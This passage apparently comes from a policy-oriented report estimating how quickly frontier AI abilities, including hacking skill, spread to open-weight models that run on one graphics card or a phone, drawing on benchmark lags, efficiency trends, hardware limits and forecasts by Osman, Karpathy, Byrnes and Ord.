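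Epoch then compared the two groups of models on GPQA Diamond, Arena, MMLU-Pro, which is a broad multiple-choice exam, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. For each measure, Epoch drew a straight line through each group's best results over time and calculated how many months separated the lines. The average lag was 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on Arena. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG released in July 2025, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent in December 2024.

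The four measures are not fully independent, because the Intelligence Index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Arena, the only one based on people's preferences, gave the longest lag. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

That December, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) repeated the finding and concluded that any frontier ability would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Four general measures can't cover every ability, so the data don't support a conclusion that broad.

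### What later scores suggest

Epoch doesn't appear to have updated this comparison, but its Capabilities Index makes a rough update possible. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind the index, which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. It assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

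On the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI found, from data of 1 September 2026, that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The same data show when the frontier moved past the score of each model that fits on one card:

| Model | Released | Score | Frontier passed this score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.0 | September 2024 | 3 months |
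| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 130.8 | September 2024 | 6 months |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | December 2024 | 8 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 | December 2024 | 15 months |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | April 2025 | 12 months |

The lag seems to have grown, but the scores are too uncertain to confirm this. Epoch's 90 percent range for Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is 142.1 to 148.1 points, which corresponds to a lag of 8 to 16 months. The index may also be missing a better small model.

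Developers' own figures suggest a much shorter lag. Noqta's article *Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B Beats a 397B Model on Coding Benchmarks* reports that a closely related Alibaba model scored 59.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line jobs. Claude Opus 4.5, only five months older, scored the same. The article's byline is "AI Bot", and the scores presumably come from Alibaba, so this is weak evidence. The result may also reflect the tuning that Epoch warned about, since Alibaba was advertising coding agents.

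### Larger open-weight models arrive sooner

Open-weight models too large for a graphics card are closer to the frontier than those that fit on one. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January. Epoch counted an open model as caught up if the older closed model was not significantly better. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

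Both figures may be too low. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't train on. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of models that run on one graphics card, Epoch's 6 to 12 months would become roughly 12 to 24. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the index omits them.

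The results for hacking are similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

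The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in October 2026. That figure comes from a cyber version of Epoch's index, which draws on about fifteen tests, mostly of how well a model can write exploits, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*.

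These models are still dangerous when they lag by six months. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received them in an update.

### An estimate for phones

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how far phone models lag behind the frontier, but GPQA Diamond scores allow a rough one. Gemma 4 E2B, which Google released in April 2026, scored 43.4 percent. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 42 percent in November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus scored 47 percent in February 2024. Frontier models therefore passed E2B's score about 25 months before Google released E2B.

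Gemma 4 E4B scored 58.6 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 54 percent in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1-mini reached 60 percent that September, so E4B was about 19 months behind. Gemini Nano 4, which Google built from these two models, didn't reach the public until August 2026. Counting from that release adds four months to the lag, so the full range is 19 to 29 months.

How far a small model lags the frontier depends heavily on the test. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, from August 2025, scored 61.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, putting it only 11 months behind the frontier. On MMLU-Pro it scored 51.9 percent, while Claude 3 Opus had reached 70 percent 17 months earlier. Hunyuan 4B also beat E4B on GPQA Diamond despite being older and smaller. Tuning to the test or differences in how people ran it could explain this.

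These lags affect whether a substitute will be available after a model is withdrawn. If large open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months and phone models trail it by 19 to 29, then by the time a phone model gains an ability, large open-weight models will probably have had it for at least a year.

### Why small models keep improving

One cause is algorithmic efficiency, which here means getting the same ability from less computing power in training. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level halves about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, which is a gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Epoch AI uses about three times a year, and Ho and colleagues got a higher estimate than that from their scale of abilities.

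Cheaper training doesn't by itself make a model small enough for a graphics card, but developers have used the savings to train small models for longer. Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown about threefold a year since 2022. Recent models get about 20 times as much data per parameter as a well-known 2022 study recommended for using computing power efficiently. Longer training makes sense for a developer who wants a small model, because the developer pays for it once and every user benefits from the smaller file.

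Xiao, Cai and colleagues measured progress per parameter more directly in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They defined a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. A 3-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of two. They found that the highest density among open models doubled about every three months. At that rate, the size needed for a given score would shrink sixteenfold in a year, somewhat more than the tenfold Puri found.

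Google's models improved more slowly on at least one test. Gemma 3 27B scored 43 percent on GPQA Diamond in March 2025, and E2B matched it 13 months later with 5.1 billion parameters, about a fifth as many. E2B is nearly 12 times smaller than Gemma 3 27B if only its 2.3 billion effective parameters are counted. Even this comparison overstates the improvement, because E2B reasoned at length before answering and Gemma 3 did not.

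These rates provide a check on the phone estimate. Going from a 32-billion-parameter model, which fits on one graphics card, to a 4-billion-parameter phone model requires an eightfold reduction. This would take about 9 months under the densing law and 15 months at a fivefold reduction a year. If models for one card are 12 months behind the frontier, phone models would be 21 to 27 months behind, which is within the range estimated from GPQA scores.

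Distillation can transfer a skill faster than these averages suggest. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model and, at about the same time, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model it had trained on R1's outputs. In Epoch AI's data, the distilled model scored 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, while Alibaba's own version from four months earlier scored 47 percent. On MMLU-Pro, the gain was only 4 points, from 70 to 74. Distillation seems to have greatly improved the model's reasoning while adding little new knowledge.

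### Why the largest developers still get there first

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Lennart Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown argue that improving efficiency doesn't necessarily let small developers and private owners catch up with the frontier, because it has two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of ability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the largest developers, gets more ability from the resources they already have.

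Suppose that training efficiency triples each year and a frontier model costs $90 million to train. A year later, a developer with $30 million can train an equally capable model, but a developer with $90 million can train one that would have cost $270 million the year before. Large developers therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, even as old abilities spread.

The argument is about training, but similar reasoning applies to running a model, since a data centre can also use whatever makes a model efficient enough for a laptop. This reasoning implies that a company or government will usually see a dangerous ability on a server before it appears on people's own machines. AISI likewise regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare. During that time, software companies could use the best closed models to find and fix flaws, and phone makers could decide what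 to keep off their devices.

The lead is much less reassuring if an attack requires only a fixed level of ability. Someone who can already design a working attack on a hospital's unpatched software doesn't need the best model. A better model in a data centre will protect that hospital only if somebody uses it to find the flaw and the hospital installs the fix.

### Agent skills and rare knowledge

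The ability to finish long jobs may take longer to reach small models than their test scores suggest. AISI's simulated attacks provide some evidence of this, although AISI tested only large open-weight models. One simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months, compared with four months on the short tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro equalled Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse in this simulation than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a less capable model seven months older than V4-Pro.

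AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model may stall for lack of one hacking skill rather than an inability to plan. The simulations also have no defenders trying to stop the model, so a real network could be harder to attack.

Results for models under 40 billion parameters are mixed. Gemma 4 31B did much worse on the long tasks in Terminal Bench Hard than on GPQA Diamond. The Qwen model, by contrast, reportedly tied with Claude Opus 4.5, but on a test that its developer chose to advertise.

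Ho and colleagues found that a model's general ability, as measured on their scale, predicted METR's time horizon fairly well. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that a model completes half the time. It grew in proportion to e^(3.69C), where C is the model's ability on the scale. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B is 11 points behind GPT-5.3-Codex on Epoch's index, or about 0.47 units on the original scale. If the relationship holds for small models, a rough estimate is that an agent running on GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks nearly six times as long as one running on Qwen.

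An attacker can partly make up for a weaker model by running it for longer. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon for hacking rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the testers raised its limit from two million tokens to ten million. Someone who owns a graphics card pays only for electricity and can run repeated attempts for days. This helps most when the model can check whether an attempt has worked, as it often can with software.

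It helps less with biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory. Small models also retain rare facts poorly. Epoch found that the lag on MMLU-Pro was no longer than the lag on GPQA Diamond, but MMLU-Pro mostly tests textbook knowledge rather than the unpublished tricks that make a difficult experiment succeed. The lag for such tricks is therefore probably longer than 12 months, unless a developer trains a small model on that knowledge or the model can look it up.

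### A test of the trend with dates

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra Critical that September, so the 6-to-12-month estimate can be tested. If it holds for hacking, a model that runs on one graphics card should match GPT-5.3-Codex between August 2026 and February 2027, and Astra between March and September 2027.

The first period has begun, but no published test appears to show that a model under 40 billion parameters matches GPT-5.3-Codex at hacking. Based on Epoch's general index, one could arrive close to the February deadline. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B was 11 points behind GPT-5.3-Codex on that index in April 2026, and at 14 points a year, small models would close the gap around the end of January 2027.

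Extrapolating from the open-weight results gives similar dates. GLM-5.2 equalled GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's short tasks in June 2026. On Epoch's index, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B roughly matched much larger open-weight models 5 to 9 months after they reached that level. If a model that runs on one graphics card follows GLM-5.2 after the same delay, it would match GPT-5.3-Codex on those tasks between November 2026 and March 2027.

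The most interesting candidate so far is Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), a Russian news report from November, gives its size as 26.4 billion parameters, or about 20 gigabytes. The model passes each token through its middle layers three times, which adds computation without making the file larger. The company showed it building a working flight simulator offline on a MacBook Pro.

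Thinking Machines claims that Inkling 2 Mini beats other open models under 100 billion parameters on several programming tests, including DeepSWE, where it reports a score of 48.2 percent. Nobody has independently confirmed these results. Programming skill is useful for hacking, but the company reports no hacking test score that could be compared with GPT-5.3-Codex's.

AISI could settle much of this by giving Inkling 2 Mini, or a later model of similar size, the same 70 tasks under the same conditions. If such a model matched GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty by the end of February 2027, the trend would hold for short hacking tasks. The model would also have to match GPT-5.3-Codex in The Last Ones to show that the trend holds for long attacks. If independent testers tried the best small models and all of them fell well short, the estimate would be too short for hacking. If nobody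 has run the tests by the end of February, the lack of results will not be evidence for or against the estimate.

Even if the small model clearly matched GPT-5.3-Codex, that would not show it could cause a catastrophe, because OpenAI applied the High rating to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution. Astra's Critical rating is a more important test and harder to predict. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has recorded, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but it cautions that its results don't indicate whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. When developers limit access to their strongest models, competitors also have fewer answers to distil, which could lengthen the lag.

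If the phone estimate also applied to hacking, a phone model would match GPT-5.3-Codex between September 2027 and July 2028, and Astra between April 2028 and February 2029. Matching them on long attacks would probably take longer.

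## Will phones and laptops be able to run capable agents?

Good laptops and desktops already run agents, and phones can run weak ones. By about the end of 2027, a desktop with one expensive gaming graphics card will probably run an agent comparable to the best open-weight models of mid-2026. Phones will probably take at least a year longer, and long jobs would still strain their memory, cooling and batteries. This gap matters for withdrawal because a determined attacker can buy the desktop, while a fault shared by every copy of a model does the most harm on devices that millions of people own, such as phones.

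### How fast a model can run

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the processor has to fetch every weight it uses from memory, and on personal devices the fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic. This puts a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver each second. It is about 80 gigabytes in a current flagship phone and about 1,800 gigabytes in Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card. At 4 bits, each weight takes half a byte, which gives these ceilings:

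| Model | Machine | Weights in memory | Read per token | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, all active | Flagship phone | 2 GB | 2 GB | 40 |
| 30 billion, all active | RTX 5090 | 15 GB | 15 GB | 120 |
| 30 billion, 3 billion active | RTX 5090 | 15 GB | 1.5 GB | 1,200 |
| 1 trillion, 32 billion active | Workstation with 800 GB/s | 500 GB | 16 GB | 50 |

The first row is about the limit for phones. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola run models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters at 4-bit precision.

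Real speeds fall well below these ceilings, especially for models with few active parameters, because other work starts to take up most of the time. The Merkle reported that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, runs a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on a laptop with an Nvidia 5090 chip at about 90 tokens a second. That model activates about 3 billion parameters per token, and the laptop chip has about half the bandwidth of the desktop card, so the ceiling would be around 600 tokens a second. Even so, 90 tokens a second is much faster than anyone can read.

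The last row of the table describes a model like Kimi K2.6. Its speed would be acceptable, but its 500 gigabytes of weights would fill the memory of 16 RTX 5090s. An owner could leave the weights on a solid-state drive and fetch 16 gigabytes for each token, but at 10 gigabytes a second, each token would take 1.6 seconds. The largest open-weight models therefore need a machine that costs far more than an ordinary desktop, although one person can still own it.

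### Memory for a long job

An agent also needs memory for what it has already read and written. For each earlier token, the model keeps intermediate results called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers. In each layer it keeps 8 keys and 8 values per token, each made up of 128 numbers of 2 bytes:

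2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with a founding member of OpenAI, Patel gives the same figure of about 320 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a context of 128,000 tokens would take about 42 gigabytes, more than the model's weights take at 4 bits.

Long contexts also slow a model down, because the processor must read the keys and values along with the weights. Suppose a phone model with 4 billion parameters stores 100 kilobytes of keys and values per token. After 20,000 tokens, they fill 2 gigabytes, as much as the weights, and the model's maximum speed drops from 40 tokens a second to 20.

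Developers have found ways to reduce this memory use. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, for example, keeps a growing store of keys and values in only 10 of its 40 layers. An agent's software can also discard old material, though the agent may need it later.

### How long a long job takes

A serious agent task can use millions of tokens, and Lyptus Research's hacking tests allowed up to ten million. Generating 5 million tokens would take about 46 hours at 30 tokens a second, or about 15 hours on Buterin's laptop.

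These times overestimate how long most agents would take, because agents read much more than they write, and a model can process many input tokens each time it fetches its weights. For example, *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) reports that a web-browsing agent built on GPT-5 read about 147,000 tokens per task and wrote about 13,000, so only 8 percent of its tokens were output.

If the same split held for a job of 5 million tokens, the agent would write about 400,000 tokens, which takes just under four hours at 30 tokens a second. If it read ten times as fast as it wrote, reading the rest would take a little over four hours. The whole job would then take about eight hours instead of 46, which is slow for someone waiting to book a flight but short enough to run overnight.

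### Keeping the model in flash storage

Phones have much less working memory than flash storage, which holds apps and photos. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, which at 4 bits each would take up 10 gigabytes of working memory on an iPhone that has 12. Apple therefore keeps the full model in flash and loads only part of it into working memory for each request.

Many large models divide their parameters into blocks called experts and choose a few of them for every token. Apple found flash too slow for this. Its model instead works in four steps:

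1. A small part of the network reads the prompt and chooses the experts that suit it.
2. The phone copies those experts from flash into working memory.
3. It combines them with shared experts, which every request uses, to form a model with 1 to 4 billion active parameters. Apple fixes the size in advance for each feature.
4. The model writes its answer, and from time to time it chooses again and loads different experts.

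Apple based the design on a method from Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*. They trained a 302-million-parameter predictor to read a prompt and score the rows and columns of the main model's weights by how useful they would be for that prompt. The main model then ran with only the highest-scoring rows and columns.

When the method cut a 9-billion-parameter model to 3 billion parameters for each prompt, the result beat an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model by 8 points on coding and 5 on mathematics. The reduced model came close to the full model and generated answers up to 41 percent faster. Choosing and loading the weights added less than a tenth of a second. These experiments used earlier models, so the gains in AFM 3 Core Advanced may differ.

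Flash storage gives a phone model room for more knowledge and specialised skills, but not for a long context. It also doesn't make the model faster than one with 4 billion parameters, because the phone still has to read all the active weights for each token.

The method suits short requests better than long agent tasks. An agent might read a web page, write some code and then draft an email, and each step could need different experts. In Hou and colleagues' training conversations, the predictor chose weights based only on the first message. Choosing again partway through, as Apple's model does, should help, but each change adds another wait while weights load from flash. Apple uses its server model for agentic tool use, which suggests that it doesn't think AFM 3 Core Advanced is ready for such work.

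### A 35-billion-parameter model on an iPhone

In *Paging the Experts* (2026), independent researcher Musa Shams tested what happens when a phone does load different experts for every token. He ran Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The model's files take about 20 gigabytes and the phone has only 12 gigabytes of memory, but his software kept most of the experts in flash storage and used only 1.9 to 2.7 gibibytes of memory (a gibibyte is about 7 percent more than a gigabyte).

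The model wrote only about 2 tokens a second in long answers. For each token, it used 8 experts in each of 40 layers, so the phone might have to load 320 experts, or about 570 megabytes. If it had to load that much for every token, the phone would need to read 17 gigabytes a second from flash to write 30 tokens a second, several times what phone storage can deliver. Keeping recently used experts in memory avoids some of the loading. In replays of five recorded tasks, 39 percent of the experts needed were already in memory under the phone's default setting.

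A 512-token answer, about a page of text, took around five minutes. The software also processed prompts one token at a time, so at the same speed the 147,000 tokens of the web-browsing task would take about 20 hours. Processing them in batches would be faster.

Given the same input, the phone and a reference version of the model on a desktop Mac eventually produced different text in all five cases. When Shams gave the reference version the phone's text so far, its predicted next token matched the phone's 97.5 percent of the time. He did not measure the quality of the answers, so the experiment shows that one of the best small open-weight models of April 2026 can run on a phone, but not that it can do useful agent work there.

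### Heat and battery

Shams estimated from a single recording that the phone used about 26.5 percent of its battery per hour while generating text. A full charge would last less than four hours and produce about 26,000 tokens. At that rate, 5 million tokens would take a month and about 190 charges. A smaller model that fits in memory would do far better, but even the eight-hour job described above would use about two full charges if the battery drained at the same rate.

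The owner can plug the phone in, but heat is harder to avoid because a phone has no fan. In a series of 128-token answers, Shams's phone went above its normal temperature level on the twelfth, and he stopped there, as planned. The phone had not crashed, and he doesn't claim it had slowed down. In another test, two identical runs differed in duration by about 11 percent even though the phone's reported temperature stayed normal throughout.

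These limits offer some protection against an attacker who secretly runs an agent on other people's phones, since many owners would notice a hot phone and a battery that lasts only four hours. They offer almost no protection against someone using their own desktop, which has fans and mains power.

### The memory shortage

Apple raised the working memory in its best iPhones from 8 gigabytes in 2023 to 12 gigabytes in 2025. Working memory then became scarce and expensive in 2026 because manufacturers had shifted production towards the kinds that AI data centres use. Higher prices give phone makers a reason to delay the next increase and to put less memory in their cheaper models.

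A delay in adding phone memory would probably have a limited effect on when capable phone agents arrive, because models are shrinking much faster than phone memory is growing. Going from 12 to 18 gigabytes would make room for a model 1.5 times as large. If the size needed for a given test score halves every three and a half months, as the densing law implies, developers can make up for that difference in about two months by improving their models. If the size falls fivefold each year, which is slower, they need about three months. Context is an exception, because a model with fewer parameters does not necessarily need proportionally less memory to store the material it has processed.

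The shortage could have a greater effect on how many people own a capable device. Only six iPhone models have enough memory to run AFM 3 Core Advanced. If most people keep phones with 8 gigabytes or less, a fault in a capable local agent would affect fewer devices.

### Agents that already run locally

The best-documented small agent is Fara-7B, which Microsoft released as an open-weight model in November 2025. It has 7 billion parameters and does tasks on websites, such as finding a hotel room or comparing prices. At each step, it processes a new screenshot of the browser window, writes a short thought, and chooses one action, such as clicking at a particular point or typing text. It keeps all its thoughts and actions but only the three latest screenshots, since each screenshot can take thousands of tokens.

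Awadallah and colleagues tested it on live websites with a limit of 100 steps per task. They compared it with agents that used OpenAI's server models. WebTailBench is Microsoft's own test, with 609 tasks. The figures are percentages of tasks completed:

| Test | Fara-7B | GPT-4o agent | GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 73.5 | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 34.1 | 34.6 | 57.7 |
| DeepShop | 26.2 | 16.0 | 49.1 |
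| WebTailBench | 38.4 | 30.8 | 60.4 |

Fara-7B matched or beat the GPT-4o agent about 18 months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. It did much worse than the GPT-5 agent, and it failed most of the tasks in three of the four tests. The comparison with GPT-4o favours Fara-7B somewhat, because Microsoft trained it specifically for web tasks, while GPT-4o is a general model.

At 4 bits, the model's weights would take 3.5 gigabytes, so they would fit on a recent phone, where it could generate at most about 23 tokens a second. Microsoft intended the model to run on people's own devices, but these results measure its skill, not how fast a phone or laptop would complete the tasks.

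Fara-7B's training method matters more for the future than its scores. Agents built on larger models attempted tasks on real websites, other models checked the results, and Microsoft trained the small model on 145,000 successful sessions. Each session cost about $1 to produce, so a developer could create the data to teach a small model a narrow agent skill for roughly $145,000. Data for hacking skills might cost more, because the larger models would have to succeed at the tasks first, but software can often check whether an attack has worked.

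Even the group of larger agents had trouble with long tasks. Awadallah and colleagues discarded up to 25 percent of the completed sessions in which the agents shopped for three to seven items, because the agents had repeatedly got stuck in loops, compared with 7.5 percent for single items. A small model trained on the larger agents' successes may learn some of their ways of recovering from mistakes, but it is less capable than they are when something unfamiliar happens.

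Awadallah and colleagues trained Fara-7B to stop before it makes a purchase, sends a message or enters personal information, unless the user approves. Buterin's own agent likewise needs a person's approval before it sends messages to anyone else. These safeguards protect users against mistakes but not against an attacker, who could retrain the model or remove the approval step.

Larger local models can do a wider range of work. Osman (2026) writes in *The Desktop Frontier* that no local model worked properly in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, until Z.AI released GLM-4.5 in July 2025. Even the smaller version needed four older gaming cards or one professional card. A year later, he said, a single gaming card could run a much more capable model. Ahmad Osman founded Osmantic, a company that promotes local AI. His account is an experienced user's impression, since he gave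 no success rates.

### Osman's forecast for a gaming card

Osman forecast at a conference in mid-2026 that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would run on one 32-gigabyte RTX 5090 by late 2027. This was his main forecast. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. He expected a much smaller model to match it, not GLM-5.2 itself to be compressed to fit on the card.

Osman used the densing law to calculate that it would take 17 months. If the number of parameters needed halves every three and a half months, it falls from 744 billion to about 26 billion in that time, and a model of that size fits comfortably on the card. If the number instead falls fivefold a year, as it did between two of Google's models, the same reduction takes about 25 months, and the forecast comes true in the summer of 2028.

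Osman called his date conservative. That may be true for short hacking tasks, since recent lags suggest a match by March 2027, but the date looks optimistic for rare knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a storage capacity of 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GLM-5.2 could hold 186 gigabytes of facts, while a 26-billion-parameter model could hold 6.5 gigabytes. The smaller model might reason as well as GLM-5.2, but it would have to look up many of the facts that GLM-5.2 can store.

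The forecast is also hard to check because Osman didn't name a test that the new model should pass. A write-up of his talk notes that the densing law is based on 51 models' results on five general tests and can't establish how fast coding agents will improve. It adds that Qwen 3.6 27B, one of Osman's main examples, beats a much larger Qwen model on some coding tests but loses to it on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

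This forecast concerns an expensive desktop. For phones, Osman claimed only that an iPhone can already run a model as good as GPT-4o, and he didn't say which model or how he compared the two. Fara-7B's results make his claim plausible for simple web tasks.

His method can be extended to phones. A 4-billion-parameter model would take 26 months to match GLM-5.2 under the densing law and 39 months at the slower rate, so phones would reach GLM-5.2's level between about September 2028 and the autumn of 2029. The benchmark lags suggested an earlier date for similar hacking skill, between September 2027 and July 2028. These estimates differ by a year or more, which makes them too rough for planning around a particular date. Both also assume that small models will keep improving at the same rate, even at sizes that leave little room for knowledge.

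### Karpathy's cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy expects small models to improve by dropping most of their stored knowledge. According to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025), he described a "cognitive core" in June 2025, a model with a few billion parameters that would run all the time on every personal computer. It would reason and use tools well, and would look up facts it hadn't stored.

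In his later interview with Patel, he said he thought that in 20 years people could have a very productive conversation with a model of only a billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model takes up half a gigabyte, and a current phone could run it at up to 160 tokens a second. His forecast therefore applies to phones, but it is a distant one, and it covers conversation with a model that reasons well and can identify gaps in its knowledge, not an agent that can carry out a month of work.

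Karpathy argues that today's models are large mainly because they memorise the internet, most of which is rubbish. If developers used good models to select better training text and then distilled those models, a small model could keep the methods of thinking without the trivia. He says it would still need some knowledge, because a model that had to look up everything could hardly think.

Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, raises the deeper objection that reasoning itself may require many parameters. He cites research by Anthropic in which larger models had more abstract concepts. Asked about dogs, a small model used only its concept of a dog, while a large one also used broader concepts such as "animal" or "pet". If good reasoning depends on such concepts and they don't fit in a small model, then removing facts will not be enough to make a capable model small. He adds that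 a model may be unable to use a technique without retaining the examples from which it learned it.

Patel made the opposite objection. He pointed out that gpt-oss-20b was already much better than the original GPT-4, which he put at over a trillion parameters, and asked why the core should need as many as a billion. Neither man had evidence to settle the minimum size. The recent trend supports Patel over the range of sizes developers have tried so far, but it doesn't show how small models will eventually get.

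Karpathy is less optimistic about agents in general. He estimated that they were about a decade away from working like an employee or an intern, partly because they could not keep learning from experience. If he is right, even the best agents in data centres will fall short for years, and it is less urgent to know when phones will be able to run such agents.

### Byrnes on the hardware that human-level AI needs

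The strongest claim is from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who argued in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that a single gaming graphics card will probably be enough to run an AI that thinks as well and as quickly as a person. He did not say when anyone would build such an AI.

Byrnes treats the amount of computation the human brain does as an upper limit on what human-level thinking requires, and estimates that a gaming card can supply it. He also argues that what a person has learned amounts to no more than about 100 billion bits, even though the brain has about 100 trillion synapses (the connections between its cells). That is 12.5 gigabytes, which fits easily in the memory of an RTX 5090 but would slightly exceed the total memory of a 12-gigabyte phone, though Byrnes's claim was about gaming cards, not phones.

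Most of the argument about memory depends on that estimate. If each synapse instead needed one byte, the brain's knowledge would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times what the card holds. Byrnes also notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, expects human-level AI to need even less hardware, while a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put the requirement orders of magnitude higher.

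Byrnes's conclusion is about what hardware could eventually do with the right software. Even if he is right, the first human-level AI could still need one of the world's largest data centres, and it could take researchers years to learn how to run it on a gaming graphics card. His argument is a reason to doubt that ordinary hardware will always be too weak, but it doesn't show when a company would need to be able to withdraw such an AI.

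### Abilities that need heavy computing at run time

These forecasts assume that abilities will eventually fit into a small set of weights. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers a future in which abilities depend more on how much computing people use each time they run a model, for example to let it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. According to research he cites, a tenfold increase in this computing can improve results as much as a three- to tenfold increase in the computing used for initial training, although the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

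Ord imagines that training stalls at about the level of GPT-5 while developers use 100 times as much computing power to answer each question. A thief who stole the weights would have to pay for that computing power, so the weights alone would be worth less. Ord concludes that open-weight models would become "somewhat" less risky.

The same applies to a person with one gaming card. At its ceiling of 120 tokens a second, the card takes about 12 hours to write 5 million tokens. Making 100 attempts of that length one after another takes 48 days, while a data centre can run them side by side in about the time of one. A gaming card can narrow the gap by working on several attempts each time it fetches the weights, but its memory and processor limit how many. On a phone, the 100 attempts would take months and hundreds of battery charges.

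How much this protects people depends on the crime. Leicht, in *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, thinks expensive run-time computing helps prevent misuse in the short term, because extortionists and other criminals in many misuse scenarios have few resources. That is convincing for a fraud that needs thousands of cheap conversations. But Ord acknowledges that someone who needs only a few answers, for example about chemical or biological weapons, could afford a lot of computing for each one. More models would then be capable enough for that person's purposes.

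Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, likewise warns that a less heavily trained model can match frontier abilities if it has enough time to run. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives a small-scale example, in which a Llama model with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 8 billion after searching through many possible answers.

Ord's argument also doesn't favour large data centres specifically. Training works best when all the chips are in one place, but people can spread run-time computing over many smaller sites. He expects this to make monitoring data centres and controlling chip exports less effective. An attacker who couldn't run a long job at home might rent chips from several companies, none of which would need to know what the job was.

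Finally, developers may be able to use heavy run-time computing to improve a model's weights. Ord describes how Google DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program searched thousands of positions before each move, and its developers repeatedly trained its neural network to choose the same moves without searching. The final network played at a professional level without search, with a rating of 3,055 when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. It was still far weaker than the program with search, which had a rating of 5,185.

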